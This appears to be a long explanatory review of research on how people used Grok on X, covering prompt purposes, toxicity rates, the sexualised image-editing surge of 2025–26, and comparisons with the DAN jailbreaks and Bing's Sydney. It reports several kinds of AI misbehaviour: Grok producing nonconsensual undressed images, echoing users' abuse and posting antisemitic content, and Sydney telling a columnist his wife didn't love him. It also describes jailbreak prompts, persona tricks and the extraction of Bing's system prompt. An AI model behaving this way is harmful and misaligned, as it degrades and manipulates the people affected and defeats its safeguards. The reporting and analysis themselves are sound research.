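Three research teams took large samples of Grok's public exchanges on X in 2025 and found that users mostly wanted information or help with an argument. News reports can give the impression that people mostly used Grok to produce abuse, because they concentrate on its worst posts.

*Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted more than 7.1 million posts prompting Grok in the last seven days of August 2025. The average over the whole study, which ran until November, was about 3.9 million a week (23,200 an hour). Use rose sharply on 27 August, the day Grok's account posted a marketing video that drew more than 78 million views. The researchers could not confirm that the video caused the rise. If it did, the extra exchanges it brought would include more provocations, even if provocations stayed the same share of the total.

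### Information, fact-checks and arguments

The largest collection is *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,098,394 posts in 182,707 threads from March to early October 2025. The researchers searched for Grok's replies in each six-hour block, usually took up to 300 conversations per block, and traced each one back through the earlier posts. They recovered every post in 89.7% of the threads.

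Software sorted the threads into 1,112 topics. The ten most common included Nigerian politics, the war in Ukraine, vaccine safety and racial disparities. After reading examples, Migliarini and colleagues concluded that users often treat Grok as an authority that can settle political disputes. One user asked it to choose between three Nigerian presidential candidates on competence and credibility, and it picked Peter Obi. On their project page, they say users treat Grok "like a referee", but they don't report what share of the threads fits this description.

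Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 prompts with Grok's replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025 and had a language model assign each prompt one of nine purposes. Requests for information made up 36.6% of prompts, requests to verify a claim 17.8%, debate 12.5% and humour 9.9%. By this count, people often used Grok to settle disputes, but most prompts had other purposes.

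Mei and colleagues reached a higher figure by classifying the role Grok played in each interaction. They collected 41,735 English-language interactions, about 500 a day, between 15 August and 17 November 2025. After reading roughly 1,000 of them closely, they defined ten roles and used a language model to assign one to every interaction.

| Role | What users got or wanted from Grok | Share |
|---|---|---|
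| Oracle | Information on almost anything | 34.6% |
| Advocate | Support for their side of an argument | 19.4% |
| Adversary | An opponent that disagreed with them | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | A ruling on a disputed claim | 11.2% |
| Creative partner | Stories, jokes, games and role-play | 7.4% |
| Platform guardian | A defender of accuracy and civility on X | 5.3% |
| Stooge | A target to attack as a tool of Musk or the mainstream media | 5.0% |
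| Three smaller roles | Advice, or information about X or Grok itself | 5.0% |

"Adversary" here means that Grok opposed a user's view, not that the user was attacking Grok's safeguards. The adversary, advocate and truth arbiter roles together account for 42.8% of interactions.

Grok's roles varied with users' interests. Mei and colleagues grouped users by what they wrote in their profiles. Grok acted as an advocate in 31.4% of interactions with a group focused on political identity and 30.5% with a patriotic, conservative group. The conservative group was also among the most likely to treat Grok as an adversary or a stooge, even though Musk had advertised it as the most "based" chatbot. These users seem to have judged Grok more by its answers than by its advertised personality.

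Three-quarters of the accounts were at least 601 days old, so most of these people had joined X well before Grok began replying in threads. Grok's image is therefore unlikely to have drawn most of them to the platform. Many already used X to argue about politics, and they brought Grok into those arguments.

### How many requests were hostile

Bobek and colleagues found that 0.4% of prompts, or about 680 in the sample, were harassment, which is the closest figure to an attempt rate. Their examples include asking Grok to make someone in a picture bald and obese, and to "define woke for this idiot".

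This category is both too broad and too narrow to measure provocation. It includes insults aimed at Grok, such as "How can you be this dumb?", which are abusive but don't necessarily seek a forbidden reply. It leaves out provocations phrased as jokes, because each prompt could have only one label and humour was a separate category. The language model's labels also agreed only moderately with the human assistants' labels. Because the category is so rare, a few mislabelled prompts per thousand can change its size a lot.

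A bigger problem is that all three teams sampled conversations from posts Grok had answered. Mei and colleagues found that it replied to only about 62% of posts that mentioned it. Many of the unanswered posts were probably harmless, since xAI limited how much non-paying users could use the bot. But if Grok also failed to answer some offensive requests, as seems to have happened in March 2026, the samples would miss them and make users look better behaved than they were.

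Migliarini and colleagues came close to measuring provocation directly. They told a Google model to look for trolling and to distinguish people who wanted to disrupt a conversation from people who were angry about the topic. The paper includes the instructions but not the share of conversations the model marked as trolling.

After a user joked about wanting to see AI go on a three-day bender, someone asked Grok whether AI could drink. Grok said that it had no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes. Another user asked how a character from a children's anime series would handle "jewish subversion". Grok described her as brave and kind and said that the phrase did not belong in her world. The second request was clearly a provocation, but a count of toxic replies would not include it because Grok's reply was not toxic.

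### The 366 flagged replies

Migliarini and colleagues ran Grok's replies through the toxicity detector Detoxify to find harmful output. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%. Three people then read every flagged reply to work out what had led to it.

Detoxify labelled 150 of the replies obscene, 63 insulting and 36 sexually explicit. The other 117 received only a general "toxicity" label. Detoxify labelled no replies as threats or *identity attacks*, meaning hostility toward people because of their race, religion or a similar characteristic.

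Even at this low rate, Grok could produce enough toxic replies to cause regular scandals, since journalists need only a few for a story. If Grok answered 62% of the 7.1 million posts from the busy week in August, and 0.09% of its answers were toxic, it would have produced about 4,000 toxic replies in seven days. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different studies.

The reviewers found that Grok's toxic replies were rarely unprompted and mostly followed two patterns. In one, the user asked Grok to play a character. For example, one user asked it to translate a message of condolence about deadly rains in Nepal in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words, and it did. In the other, Grok copied the user's tone. One user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok and used a slur. Grok correctly explained how heat affects muscle proteins,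 but swore a lot too.

Migliarini and colleagues don't report how many of the 366 replies fit each pattern. They call Grok's alignment "shallow" because users got past its limits by asking for a style and didn't need a complicated jailbreak. They found no case of Grok complying with a direct request for something dangerous, such as bomb-making instructions.

Whether these replies are failures depends partly on what xAI had advertised. It had promised a chatbot that joked and, in one mode, swore, so a user who asks for a profane Snoop Dogg impression is asking for roughly what was advertised. Copying a rude user's tone also suits a character meant to banter. xAI later blamed some of the July 2025 failures on an instruction to match the tone of posts.

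Both patterns are consistent with the invitation explanation, but neither is good evidence for it, because both also occur with other chatbots. People ask all kinds of chatbots to play characters, and tone copying is not limited to Grok. Yan and colleagues compared the average toxicity of users' messages with that of the replies in each shared conversation, and the two rose together on all five services they studied. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put conversations in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated, was 0.57 for Grok and 0.66 for ChatGPT using Detoxify. Using OpenAI's moderation tool, it was 0.61 for Grok and 0.63 for ChatGPT.

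These correlations suggest that the link between rude users and rude replies is no stronger for Grok than for ChatGPT, which OpenAI did not advertise as a rebel. An edgy image may still matter if it leads more users to be rude. The correlations don't prove that the bots copy users' rudeness, because a user who requests an obscene story and the bot that writes it will both score highly.

### Why July 2025 left no trace

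The table of flagged replies lists no identity attacks, even though the collection covers July 2025, the month of Grok's antisemitic posts. This absence reflects the method more than Grok's behavior.

X had deleted many of the July posts. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that moderators may have removed the worst failures before the team could collect them, and call their rate a conservative lower bound. To protect users' privacy, they released only the posts' ID numbers, so anyone repeating the analysis must download the posts again and will also miss any deleted since.

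The researchers also halved their sampling in July and early August, to about 150 conversations per six-hour block, while they adjusted their software. At that rate, they would have collected only about 400 conversations, averaging about two Grok replies each, from the 16 hours in which xAI's faulty update was active. If one in every thousand replies during those hours had been an identity attack, the sample would probably have contained one or none. The reduced sampling also gave Grok's worst month less weight in the overall rate.

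The labelling could have hidden any identity attacks that remained. The program assigned a specific category only if a reply's general toxicity score exceeded 0.9 out of 1. It then chose the first category that fitted, checking obscenity early and identity attacks last, so a racist reply full of swear words could count as obscene. A stereotype in mild language might not reach 0.9. Grok's notorious remark about a Jewish surname, "every damn time", contains no slur and could easily have scored too low to be flagged. The reviewers read only the flagged replies, so they could not have caught any that the program missed.

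The seven languages the researchers list for their screening also leave out Hindi and Arabic, each of which made up more than 5% of the prompts in Bobek and colleagues' sample.

Mei and colleagues handled deletion better by collecting posts every hour, soon after they appeared. When they looked again 48 hours later, 15% of Grok's replies were unavailable. In most of the cases they checked, the user's prompt had also been deleted. But their study began in mid-August, after the July failures, and did not measure toxicity.

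The same difficulty would affect any later study of the "vulgar" posts of March 2026, many of which had disappeared before LBC reported on them.

### Comparing public replies with private chats

The best-known collection of private conversations is older and concerns a different chatbot. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to OpenAI's models, with no account needed, between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the chats. Like Yan and colleagues, they used Detoxify and flagged any text that scored above 0.1.

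| Collection | Chatbot and setting | Score needed for a flag | User messages flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | ChatGPT models, private and anonymous | 0.1 | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| Yan and colleagues | ChatGPT, chats that users later shared | 0.1 | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| Yan and colleagues | Grok, chats that users later shared | 0.1 | 5.2% | 3.7% |
| Migliarini and colleagues | Grok, public posts on X | 0.9 for general toxicity | Not reported | 0.09% |

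The toxicity rate in the last row looks about 40 times lower than in the row above it, but the stricter threshold could account for much of the difference. Even the rows with the same threshold are hard to compare. Grok's replies look more toxic than ChatGPT's in the shared chats, but about as toxic as ChatGPT's in the anonymous ones. ChatGPT's rate differs almost threefold between the two collections, so how researchers gather conversations can matter as much as which chatbot they study. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also warns that comparisons between these two collections mix together differences in collection method, geography and model version.

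More recent data have similar problems. The dataset *sharetrawl*, updated in September 2026, contains 244,484 publicly shared conversations, including some from Yan and colleagues' list. An AI judge flagged 10.37% of the Grok conversations as harmful, compared with 9.20% for the Chinese chatbot Kimi, 7.31% for Claude and 4.13% for ChatGPT. Most flagged conversations were marked for misinformation, which is very different from swearing. The judge also assessed each conversation as a whole, without separating what users wrote from what the bots replied.

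WildChat shows how much provocation a chatbot without an edgy image can receive when access is free and anonymous. Zhao and colleagues identified seven jailbreak prompts, widely copied from the internet, that users had sent almost 10,000 times in total. The most common, "Narotica", appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, and 62% of the replies to it were toxic. A better-known jailbreak, "Do Anything Now", came from 531 users and worked only 16% of the time.

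### What a public audience adds

People behaved differently in public. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in WildChat, but only 36 of Grok's 366 flagged replies on X, or about 10%, were sexually explicit. The two figures come from different tools, and the first counts requests while the second counts replies. Grok may also have refused such requests, or people may have deleted the results. Still, the gap is large, and the obvious reason is that many people who would ask an anonymous chatbot for pornography would not do so from an account that their friends and colleagues can see.

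A public setting can encourage other kinds of hostility. Migliarini and colleagues point out that people on social media manage how they appear to others, which gives them reasons to perform that they would not have in a private chat. Mei and colleagues describe a user who, as part of a public argument, repeatedly asked Grok to name opponents of COVID-19 vaccines who had died of the disease, ten at a time. The user asked for facts, and a toxicity filter might find nothing wrong with the answers, but the user clearly wanted to use them against other people.

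On X, a user can make Grok insult an opponent in front of other people, and the opponent may be reading the thread. When someone asks a private chatbot to insult an acquaintance, the acquaintance may never find out. The harm therefore depends on where the reply appears as well as on its content.

Few people saw most of Grok's replies. In Mei and colleagues' sample, half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304. Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44 views for Grok's replies. Migliarini and colleagues estimate that Grok's posts received 37.5% fewer responses than human posts in the same conversation.

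Provocateurs who want attention therefore usually won't get much, unless a reply is shocking enough that people share it more widely. This may help explain why attempts come in waves, as people copy the few prompts that get noticed.

### No other bot to compare

None of these studies can show what the same people would have asked a bot with a different image. Grok was already known as a rebel when each study began, and the researchers had no version of it on X that xAI advertised as polite or careful to compare it with. A harassment rate of 0.4% could mean that the advertising had little effect or that it doubled a rate that would otherwise have been 0.2%, and the samples fit both explanations equally well.

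X users can also tag AskPerplexity, an assistant from the search company Perplexity, in public threads. Researchers could compare what people who have used both bots asked each one. This would keep the platform and the users the same, but Grok is built into X and far more prominent, and people might choose one bot for jokes and the other for facts.

The Migliarini and Mei collections both end before Musk's December 2025 clip circulated, so researchers could also use them as a baseline for comparing the number of "vulgar" requests before and after it. They would need to collect the later posts within minutes of posting, before X or the users deleted them, and include requests that Grok did not answer.

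## Grok's image generator and the "spicy" setting

Grok's images, unlike its "vulgar" text, were counted both before and after Musk set an example. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images on X in nine days of late December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The second period began on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Many of the images showed women whom strangers had asked Grok to undress. But X had also given users a new way to edit photographs two days before Musk's post, so the surge has at least two plausible causes.

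### How xAI advertised the tool

On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and short videos. Users typed a description, picked one of the images and could turn it into a video with a preset called "Custom", "Normal", "Fun" or "Spicy". xAI had not defined "spicy" in 2023, but here it clearly meant sexual. An xAI employee wrote on X that the spicy mode "can do nudity", according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). Cyber Daily's *Grok's new AI image generator can make NSFW content* (2025) reported that Musk demonstrated the tool with a clip of an angel. NSFW stands for "not safe for work" and usually means sexual. Within days Musk said users had made more than 34 million images.

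The "spicy" preset could produce nudity that a user had not explicitly requested. Jess Weatherbed reported an example in The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). She asked for a picture of Swift celebrating at a music festival, then chose "spicy", and the resulting video showed Swift tearing off her clothes. When Weatherbed directly requested nude pictures, the tool returned blank squares. xAI had evidently blocked the explicit request but not the advertised setting that produced much the same result.

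xAI's written rules were stricter than this. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", sexualising children and violating anyone's privacy. It did not mention undressing, and users could reasonably disagree about whether a picture of someone in a bikini is pornographic. The August 2026 version, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which carries the company's new name, explicitly bans "undressing or nudifying real persons". Musk also described a more specific limit after the wave of undressing requests. He said that with adult settings on, American users could get "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans".

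At launch, the spicy option was not available for real photographs that users uploaded. The Consumer Federation of America and 14 other organisations warned on 14 August 2025 that xAI could remove this limit at any moment, which would "unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". (A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person.)

### From the first requests to the restrictions

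Users were asking Grok to undress people well before the December surge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technologies behind such images, cites a May 2025 report from 404 Media headlined "Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X". A person who worked with Grok's image generator told Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (*Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*) that these requests had been common since that spring and that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June 2025, an X post about the problem drew more than 27 million views.

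The later wave developed over about four weeks:

- On 17 December 2025, an account based in Canada made the earliest successful request that The Quint found in a search for recent examples. The number rose on 27 December, and by 30 December Grok had received hundreds.
- On 29 December, X introduced a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent.
- On 31 December, Musk shared the picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added to it.
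- On 2 January 2026, journalists at Reuters counted 102 requests in ten minutes to put people in bikinis. Musk posted laughing emojis in response to similar edits of famous people.
- In the following days, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period.
- On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users.
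- On 14 January, xAI announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users.

The number of images fell significantly after X restricted the tool to paying users, and their content changed too. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share showing people in minimal clothing had dropped from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January. Much of this drop must have come before xAI announced its technical limits, so the company may have started filtering earlier, or people who wanted these images may have been unwilling to pay. Grok largely ignored later requests for bikinis on X, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

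The restrictions on X did not at first cover Grok's app and website, where AI Forensics found that users could still make far more explicit images. After X announced the restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with pictures of themselves and colleagues. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to TechStory. In some cases the reporters had told Grok that the person did not consent or would be humiliated. In June 2026, researchers told WIRED that filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, but WIRED still found deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

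### How many images were sexualised

The estimates differ mainly because the researchers defined "sexualised" differently and covered different days. In *Grok Unleashed*, written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images from the week around Christmas and New Year and had a Google model describe each one. A manual check of 100 images confirmed the model's results. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

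The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million images. It counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports 12,995 sexualised images in the sample. Oh's hourly figure comes from Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), and her overall share from TechSpot.

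| Source | Period | What it counted | Share of images | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% | None given |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

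Oh's figure comes to about 160,000 images a day, compared with an average of 200,000 for Conger and colleagues and 270,000 for the CCDH. These estimates are fairly close, given their different definitions. Chance alone would move the CCDH's 65% by less than one percentage point in a random sample of this size.

The estimate for children is less precise. The CCDH identified 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. We calculate that sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and the age of someone in a generated picture is also hard to judge. Bouchaud reached his smaller count by looking through the images that the Google model had marked as showing people aged 18 or under. He found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

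These figures count images by what they show, so they can include an invented character or an influencer who asked for a bikini picture of herself. They don't measure how many people were undressed against their will. They also cover only images that Grok posted. If it refused half of all requests, there would be twice as many attempts as images.

Bouchaud also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, which gives a closer estimate of how often users attempted such requests. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. If pictures of people in minimal clothing made up the same share of requests as of finished images, about 13% of all the posts asked for one. In the spring of 2025, Bobek and colleagues had classified only 0.4% of prompts as harassment. The categories differ and the 13% is a rough guess, but the gap is large enough that the mix of requests must have changed a lot.

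Only the ten-minute count in Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) includes both attempts and successes. Grok fully complied with at least 21 of the 102 requests and partly complied with 7 more, so at least 27% succeeded fully or partly. This is far below the 90% that the worker estimated for the previous spring. However, most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, and Reuters could not always establish what Grok had done.

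*Grok'd*, a report by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,641 requests from one hour on 7 January. About 72% concerned women, and 98% of those were sexualised. CIR searched for particular words, so these percentages describe abusive requests rather than everything people asked Grok to draw.

### Whether Musk or the new feature caused the surge

The Quint found that users had made hundreds of requests by the day before Musk's bikini picture, so he did not start the trend. At most, he made an existing practice much more popular, although PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) credits him with having "kicked off" the viral version.

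The published totals allow a rough estimate of how quickly Grok's image posting was growing before Musk joined in. The CCDH's total of 4.6 million images starts on 29 December, and Conger and colleagues' total of 4.4 million starts on 31 December. The difference suggests that Grok posted about 200,000 images on 29 and 30 December, or 100,000 a day. It posted 311,762 in the nine days before 31 December, which leaves about 110,000 for the week before the feature arrived, or 16,000 a day.

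On these figures, daily volume rose about sixfold with the new feature, then about fivefold again after Musk's posts, to an average of 490,000. Both totals are rounded and come from separate organisations, so the 200,000 could easily be wrong by half. The calculation still suggests that the feature was already spreading fast before he posted about it.

Musk may not have caused even the later increase. Use of a popular new feature can keep growing for days as more people discover it, and many users had free time over New Year. Other people promoted it too. Sophie Rain, a creator on the adult subscription site OnlyFans, joined the trend to attract attention, and her posts drew 30 million impressions on 2 January alone, according to Esports.gg's *How “Hey Grok” turned X’s AI into a sexualized free-for-all*.

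Grok's own replies were probably the most effective advertisement. Each successful edit appeared publicly below the original photo, along with the exact prompt that produced it. Lawfare reports that requests spiked once it became clear that Grok would comply. The invitation explanation holds that a company's image advertises what its chatbot will do, but X users could see what worked by scrolling down. Complaints could also spread the practice. After the Brazilian musician Julie Yukari protested about edited pictures of herself, a flood of copycats asked Grok for more explicit ones.

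There is still a good case that Musk increased the number of attempts. He replied "Perfect" when Grok put him in a bikini, and because he owns the company and has an enormous audience, his example showed users that the company approved of the joke. The Free Press Journal reports that his picture of a toaster in a bikini drew over 8 million views within a day, and that users soon posted bikini pictures of rockets, cars and historical figures. They harmed nobody, and Musk had only edited a picture of himself, but users could make the same request with a stranger's photo.

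The January surge on X came when editing became easier and popular accounts were demonstrating it. The general advertising explains less of the surge, because xAI had been promoting "spicy" content since August without producing anything like that volume. The ability to undress someone in public doesn't explain it by itself either, since users had been doing that since the spring.

Most of the people making the requests probably did not join X because of Grok's image. Of the 20 most prolific accounts in CIR's sample, 14 were created before 2025. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, an average of fewer than three each, which suggests that many people took part casually. Indicator quoted an experienced abuser who evidently saw the newcomers as a different crowd. He complained that "too many people using grok under girls post" would ruin things for those who did it in private groups.

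Many people wanted these pictures before Grok offered them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a 4chan board called *Adult Requests*, where users ask one another for sexual images of real people, including AI-made ones. That demand arose without any company advertising something edgy. Programs that undress people in photos had existed for years, but users had to find them and usually had to pay or put in some effort. X made the same thing free for anyone who could type a short reply, which would have drawn many new users whatever Grok's personality.

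Researchers would need hourly counts of requests, including refused ones, around the times of Musk's posts to separate his influence from the feature's. If requests jumped within an hour of each post and mostly came from people who had seen it, his influence would be clear. The published daily totals cannot show this. Most likely, the feature made the surge possible and Musk made it bigger, though nobody has measured by how much.

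### Customers who came for fewer limits

In June 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that two recent xAI employees estimated that "well over half" of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or other sexual uses. The report, quoted in Gruber (2026), attributed much of the demand to Grok's looser content rules. Herald Business adds that even Grok's coding model received a significant share of requests for pornography, apparently because it was cheaper. People who used a coding model for this probably chose Grok deliberately, and they seem to have done so because it would do what they wanted.

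The estimate is limited because it comes from two unnamed people, has no published method, and may reflect a few users who make hundreds of videos more than the many who ask one question. It also differs sharply from research on Grok's public text replies, which found that most people wanted information or help with an argument. Both findings could be true if people use the public bot for disputes and the private app for sexual content.

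The estimate also doesn't show that advertising brought these customers in. They could have learned about the looser rules from friends, forums or news reports. Siddiqui and colleagues report that average daily downloads of Grok were 72% higher in the first 19 days of January than in the same period of December. The scandal was giving Grok enormous publicity at the time, and Musk was boasting about its growth, so advertising, notoriety and the feature may all have contributed.

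Some customers felt cheated when xAI tightened its limits. For *‘I Want Everything Completely Uncensored’*, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the 873 complaints mentioning Grok that were held by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. A customer in Texas complained that they couldn't make "100% uncensored" deepfakes, but insisted that they never wanted to abuse anything. Another, in Minnesota, had paid for a subscription and then found that Grok blocked nearly every video request, including ones that had worked before. They called this a "bait and switch", a phrase that appears in many of the complaints.

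Novak could not verify the complaints, and people who write to a regulator are not typical customers. Many were angry about billing or usage limits. Others complained of unwanted content, including one who alleged that Grok had produced disturbing images without being asked. Some objections to the filters were reasonable. A fiction writer in New Jersey, for example, complained that Grok had refused to describe a kidnapping and lectured them about morality.

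Users on Reddit and deepfake forums complained about the tighter moderation, according to IBTimes UK. These complaints point to a drawback of advertising a product as unrestricted. Customers expect some refusals from an assistant sold as careful, but may see each new filter as a broken promise if they paid for an uncensored one. A company with an edgy image can therefore lose more customers when it adds safeguards later, because it has attracted the people most likely to leave over them.

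xAI's commercial aims may have influenced the safeguards from the start. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk was pressing to make Grok more popular and championed a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. xAI had originally told staff to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's output, to avoid teaching the model to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that policy. The advertised character may therefore have affected Grok's training as well as its written instructions.

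### Requests that are permitted but harmful

A user who selects "spicy" for a video of an invented adult is using the product as xAI advertised it, so the request is not a provocation. Someone who saw Musk's bikini picture and typed the same request under a stranger's photo may also have thought that xAI allowed it, but the harm to the stranger is the same whether or not the user thought so.

Whether xAI seemed to permit a request and whether the request harms someone else are separate questions:

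| | No real person in the image | A real person who has not agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seemed to be permitted | A "spicy" video of an invented adult | "Put her in a bikini", typed in the first days of January 2026 |
| Clearly forbidden | Evading filters to make an invented adult more explicit than xAI allows | Undressing someone on X after 14 January, or sexualising a child at any time |

A company that measures only provocations would miss the cases in the top right-hand box. If it permitted more, its measured attempt rate could fall while the number of people harmed rose. Even if the release explanation were right, fewer provocations would not reduce the harm to the women in the photos.

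Some users wanted the result to be offensive, which made their requests provocations whether or not the rules allowed them. CIR found that requests about men were often meant to humiliate them, for example by making them "gross" or dressing them as a "terrorist". The motive behind a plain bikini request is harder to judge. One user may have wanted to humiliate the woman, another to look at her body, and a third to join in a joke without thinking about her.

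xAI could have kept selling "spicy" content to adults while protecting real people who had never agreed to appear in it. By June 2026, filters had reduced Grok's undressing of real women, but WIRED still found fully explicit Grok videos of apparently invented women. Separating real people from invented ones is difficult technically as well as morally, because a generated face can closely resemble a real person's, as it did in the Taylor Swift video.

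### xAI's claim that users were to blame

X warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) likewise state that users are "responsible and accept liability" for what they enter and what Grok produces, but also that X's own terms cover the bot on X. Musk said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes cause unexpected results, which xAI would fix immediately.

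Users deserve much of the blame. They chose the photographs and typed the requests. In 97.5% of the replies Bouchaud examined, the person who prompted Grok had not written the original post. Some users continued after women publicly asked them to stop.

The reported requests were short and literal, so "hacking" is a poor description of what most of the users did. More than half of the requests CIR collected contained similar or repeated wording, which a simple filter could have caught. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its tools could produce illegal sexual images. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team had only two or three people.

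Regulators have also examined X's own conduct. India's IT ministry wrote that X had failed to prevent the misuse of Grok, and the European Commission opened an investigation into whether the way X deployed Grok on its site broke EU law. In its letter, the Consumer Federation of America had already criticised the age check, which on phones came with 2000 filled in as the user's year of birth, so a child could pass it by accepting the default.

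X's own restrictions are the best evidence against putting all the blame on users. X limited who could use the image generator and what it would draw, and within about a week Grok's public account had largely stopped undressing people in images. The company kept Grok's "spicy" branding and did not need to change what users wanted.

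## Chatbots advertised as careful and chatbots sold as uncensored

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to avoid controversy, and within weeks of its release in late 2022, users were writing a rebellious alter ego for it. The challenge explanation predicts this, because a careful chatbot gives people limits to break. But ChatGPT was also new and very popular, which could have drawn the same attackers. Some developers distribute models with the limits removed, and according to the release explanation, people should have less reason to provoke these.

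### DAN, the rebel that users wrote for ChatGPT

In December 2022, a 22-year-old college student who gave his name only as Walker posted on Reddit an alter ego for ChatGPT that he called DAN, for "Do Anything Now". He told The Washington Post (*Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN*, 2023) that he wanted to show that ChatGPT's restrictions "aren't necessarily that strict". He had probably learned about them from using ChatGPT and reading Reddit, because OpenAI did not publish its guidelines on controversial subjects until February 2023 (Fortune, 2023). If so, he was reacting more to ChatGPT's behaviour than to anything OpenAI had advertised.

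Other people soon wrote their own versions. Getahun (2023) interviewed several of them for *Breaking ChatGPT*. One, who used the name SessionGloomy, called it "just a fun task" and wanted to see whether the post would be more popular than other DAN makers' posts. David Blunk, who wrote the third version, also mentioned fun, but thought OpenAI had made ChatGPT "too restrictive". The interviewees generally agreed that some filters should exist.

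Users asked DAN who had killed President Kennedy, what it thought of Hitler and how to remove someone's teeth as painfully as possible. The replies were embarrassing for OpenAI but of little practical use to a criminal. When the prompts began to fail, apparently because OpenAI had changed the model, users rewrote them and numbered the new versions. The fifth version went viral in February 2023.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online over about a year and found 1,405 jailbreaks among them, from 803 accounts. About 79% of these accounts shared only one jailbreak, while 28 kept sharing them for more than 100 days. The count leaves out people who copied a jailbreak without posting one.

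The website FlowGPT required people to say which model their prompt was for. GPT-3.5, the model then behind the standard ChatGPT, was the target of 90% of the jailbreaks there, while the newer GPT-4 was the target of under 3%. Both models came from the same company and had much the same careful image, so something else must explain the gap, most likely that many more people used GPT-3.5. Popularity could also explain why people wrote more jailbreaks for ChatGPT than for its rivals. We cannot turn these counts into attempt rates without knowing how many people used each model.

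### Sydney, the character Microsoft tried to hide

Microsoft instructed its Bing chatbot, in a system prompt that Willison reproduced in part, to introduce itself as Bing and not to disclose its internal name, Sydney. Within days of the chatbot's announcement in February 2023, Kevin Liu, a 21-year-old start-up founder, had got it to reveal both the name and the instructions. The rule against revealing the name made it worth extracting, even though the name itself was of little interest.

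The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose then spent two hours talking to Sydney, which professed its love for him and told him that his wife didn't love him. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, he acknowledged pushing it "out of its comfort zone" to test its limits, but he had not asked for a declaration of love. Sydney also failed without being provoked. Fortune (2023) reports that the bot insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to change their attitude.

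Microsoft had invited people in more than 169 countries to test the chatbot. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft wrote that users could provoke the chatbot into an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. The company blamed confusion in long chats and the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone, much as xAI later did with Grok. Microsoft also admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

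Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. It reported that only about 1% of conversations had contained 50 or more messages, so conversations as long as Roose's were rare. That figure doesn't measure how often users tried to provoke the chatbot, because they could chat at length without trying to or try within a few messages. Nobody has published a count of the people who tried to bring out Sydney. The limit probably reduced successes more than attempts, since it ended conversations before the model drifted.

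Bing is also a poor test of how a careful image affects users, because news reports soon described the bot as "unhinged" and later users may have come looking for the wild character earlier ones had found. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the complaint he heard most often was that chatbots had become "too boring".

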